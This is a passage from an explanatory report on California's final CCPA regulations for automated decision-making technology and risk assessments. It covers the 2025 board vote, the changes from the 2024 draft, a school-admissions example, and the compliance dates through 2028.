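After another round of comments, the board approved the rules on 24 July 2025 and sent them to the Office of Administrative Law, as the National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations* reported. The vote was 5–0, with Urban, Liebert, Nonnecke, Worthe and Mactaggart in favor. De la Torre had warned in 2024 that the agency would struggle in court without Mactaggart's support. The agency now had Mactaggart's vote, but anyone suing could still quote his earlier objections.

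The main changes since formal rulemaking began were:

| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Adopted rules |
|---|---|---|
| ADMT | Includes software whose output is a key factor in a person's decision | Only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making; excluded if a qualified person reviews the case |
| Significant decisions | Includes insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and "access to" services | Lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and health care; advertising excluded |
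| Behavioral advertising | Notice, opt-out and risk assessment, even for a business's own customers | Removed; selling or sharing data still requires a risk assessment |
| AI training | Opt-out and risk assessment if the technology could be used for listed purposes | Risk assessment only, if the business intends such a use |
| Profiling at work or school | Notice, opt-out and risk assessment | Risk assessment only, for automated inferences based on systematic observation |
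| Profiling in public places | Notice, opt-out and risk assessment | Risk assessment only, for inferences from a person's presence at a sensitive location, such as a clinic |

The risk-assessment rules therefore remain much broader than the ADMT rules. They also apply to businesses that process sensitive personal information, with some exceptions for routine employment purposes. This breadth fits the statute reasonably well, because its instruction on risk assessments covers risky uses of data in general. But it does not answer Mactaggart's objection that the agency was treating whole categories of activity as risky.

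Under the 2024 drafts, the for-profit school described earlier, whose admissions officer relies heavily on a software score, would have had to give notice and either offer an opt-out or qualify for an exception. Under the adopted rules, the school has none of these duties if the officer understands the score, reads the rest of the application and can overrule the software. It may not need a risk assessment either, unless it does something else that requires one, such as selling applicants' data or using software that monitors them to infer their abilities.

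If the officer simply approves whatever the software recommends, the software is ADMT. The school must then give notice, explain its decisions on request and assess the risks. It must also offer an opt-out, unless it provides a human appeal or can show that the software works as intended and does not discriminate. A rejected applicant would have trouble telling whether the officer had simply approved the software's recommendation.

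Kemp told the July meeting that the rules would set "the gold standard" even after the changes, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) transcript. This claim is defensible for workers, because other states' general privacy laws mostly exclude them. It is harder to defend for decisions in which a human takes part.

### Dates and events since adoption

The Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on 23 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements. A business must complete any required risk assessment before starting a new activity, but has until the end of 2027 to assess activities already under way before 2026. Businesses must send the agency their first risk assessment summaries by 1 April 2028.

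In mid-2025, before the final vote, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, the threat from Washington that Mactaggart had warned about. The agency lobbied against it. In July, Kemp told the board that the Senate had voted the moratorium down and that it would have taken away important consumer protections.

Urban still chaired the board on 1 May 2026, and Liebert was still a member, according to a transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026). As of December 2026, businesses do not yet have to offer the ADMT opt-out, so the agency has not been able to enforce it or test a company's claim that its reviewers are really involved. The summaries due in 2028 will show how many risk assessments businesses have done and which activities required them. Shaikh told the board in April 2025 that the agency could use those figures to revise the list of activities.
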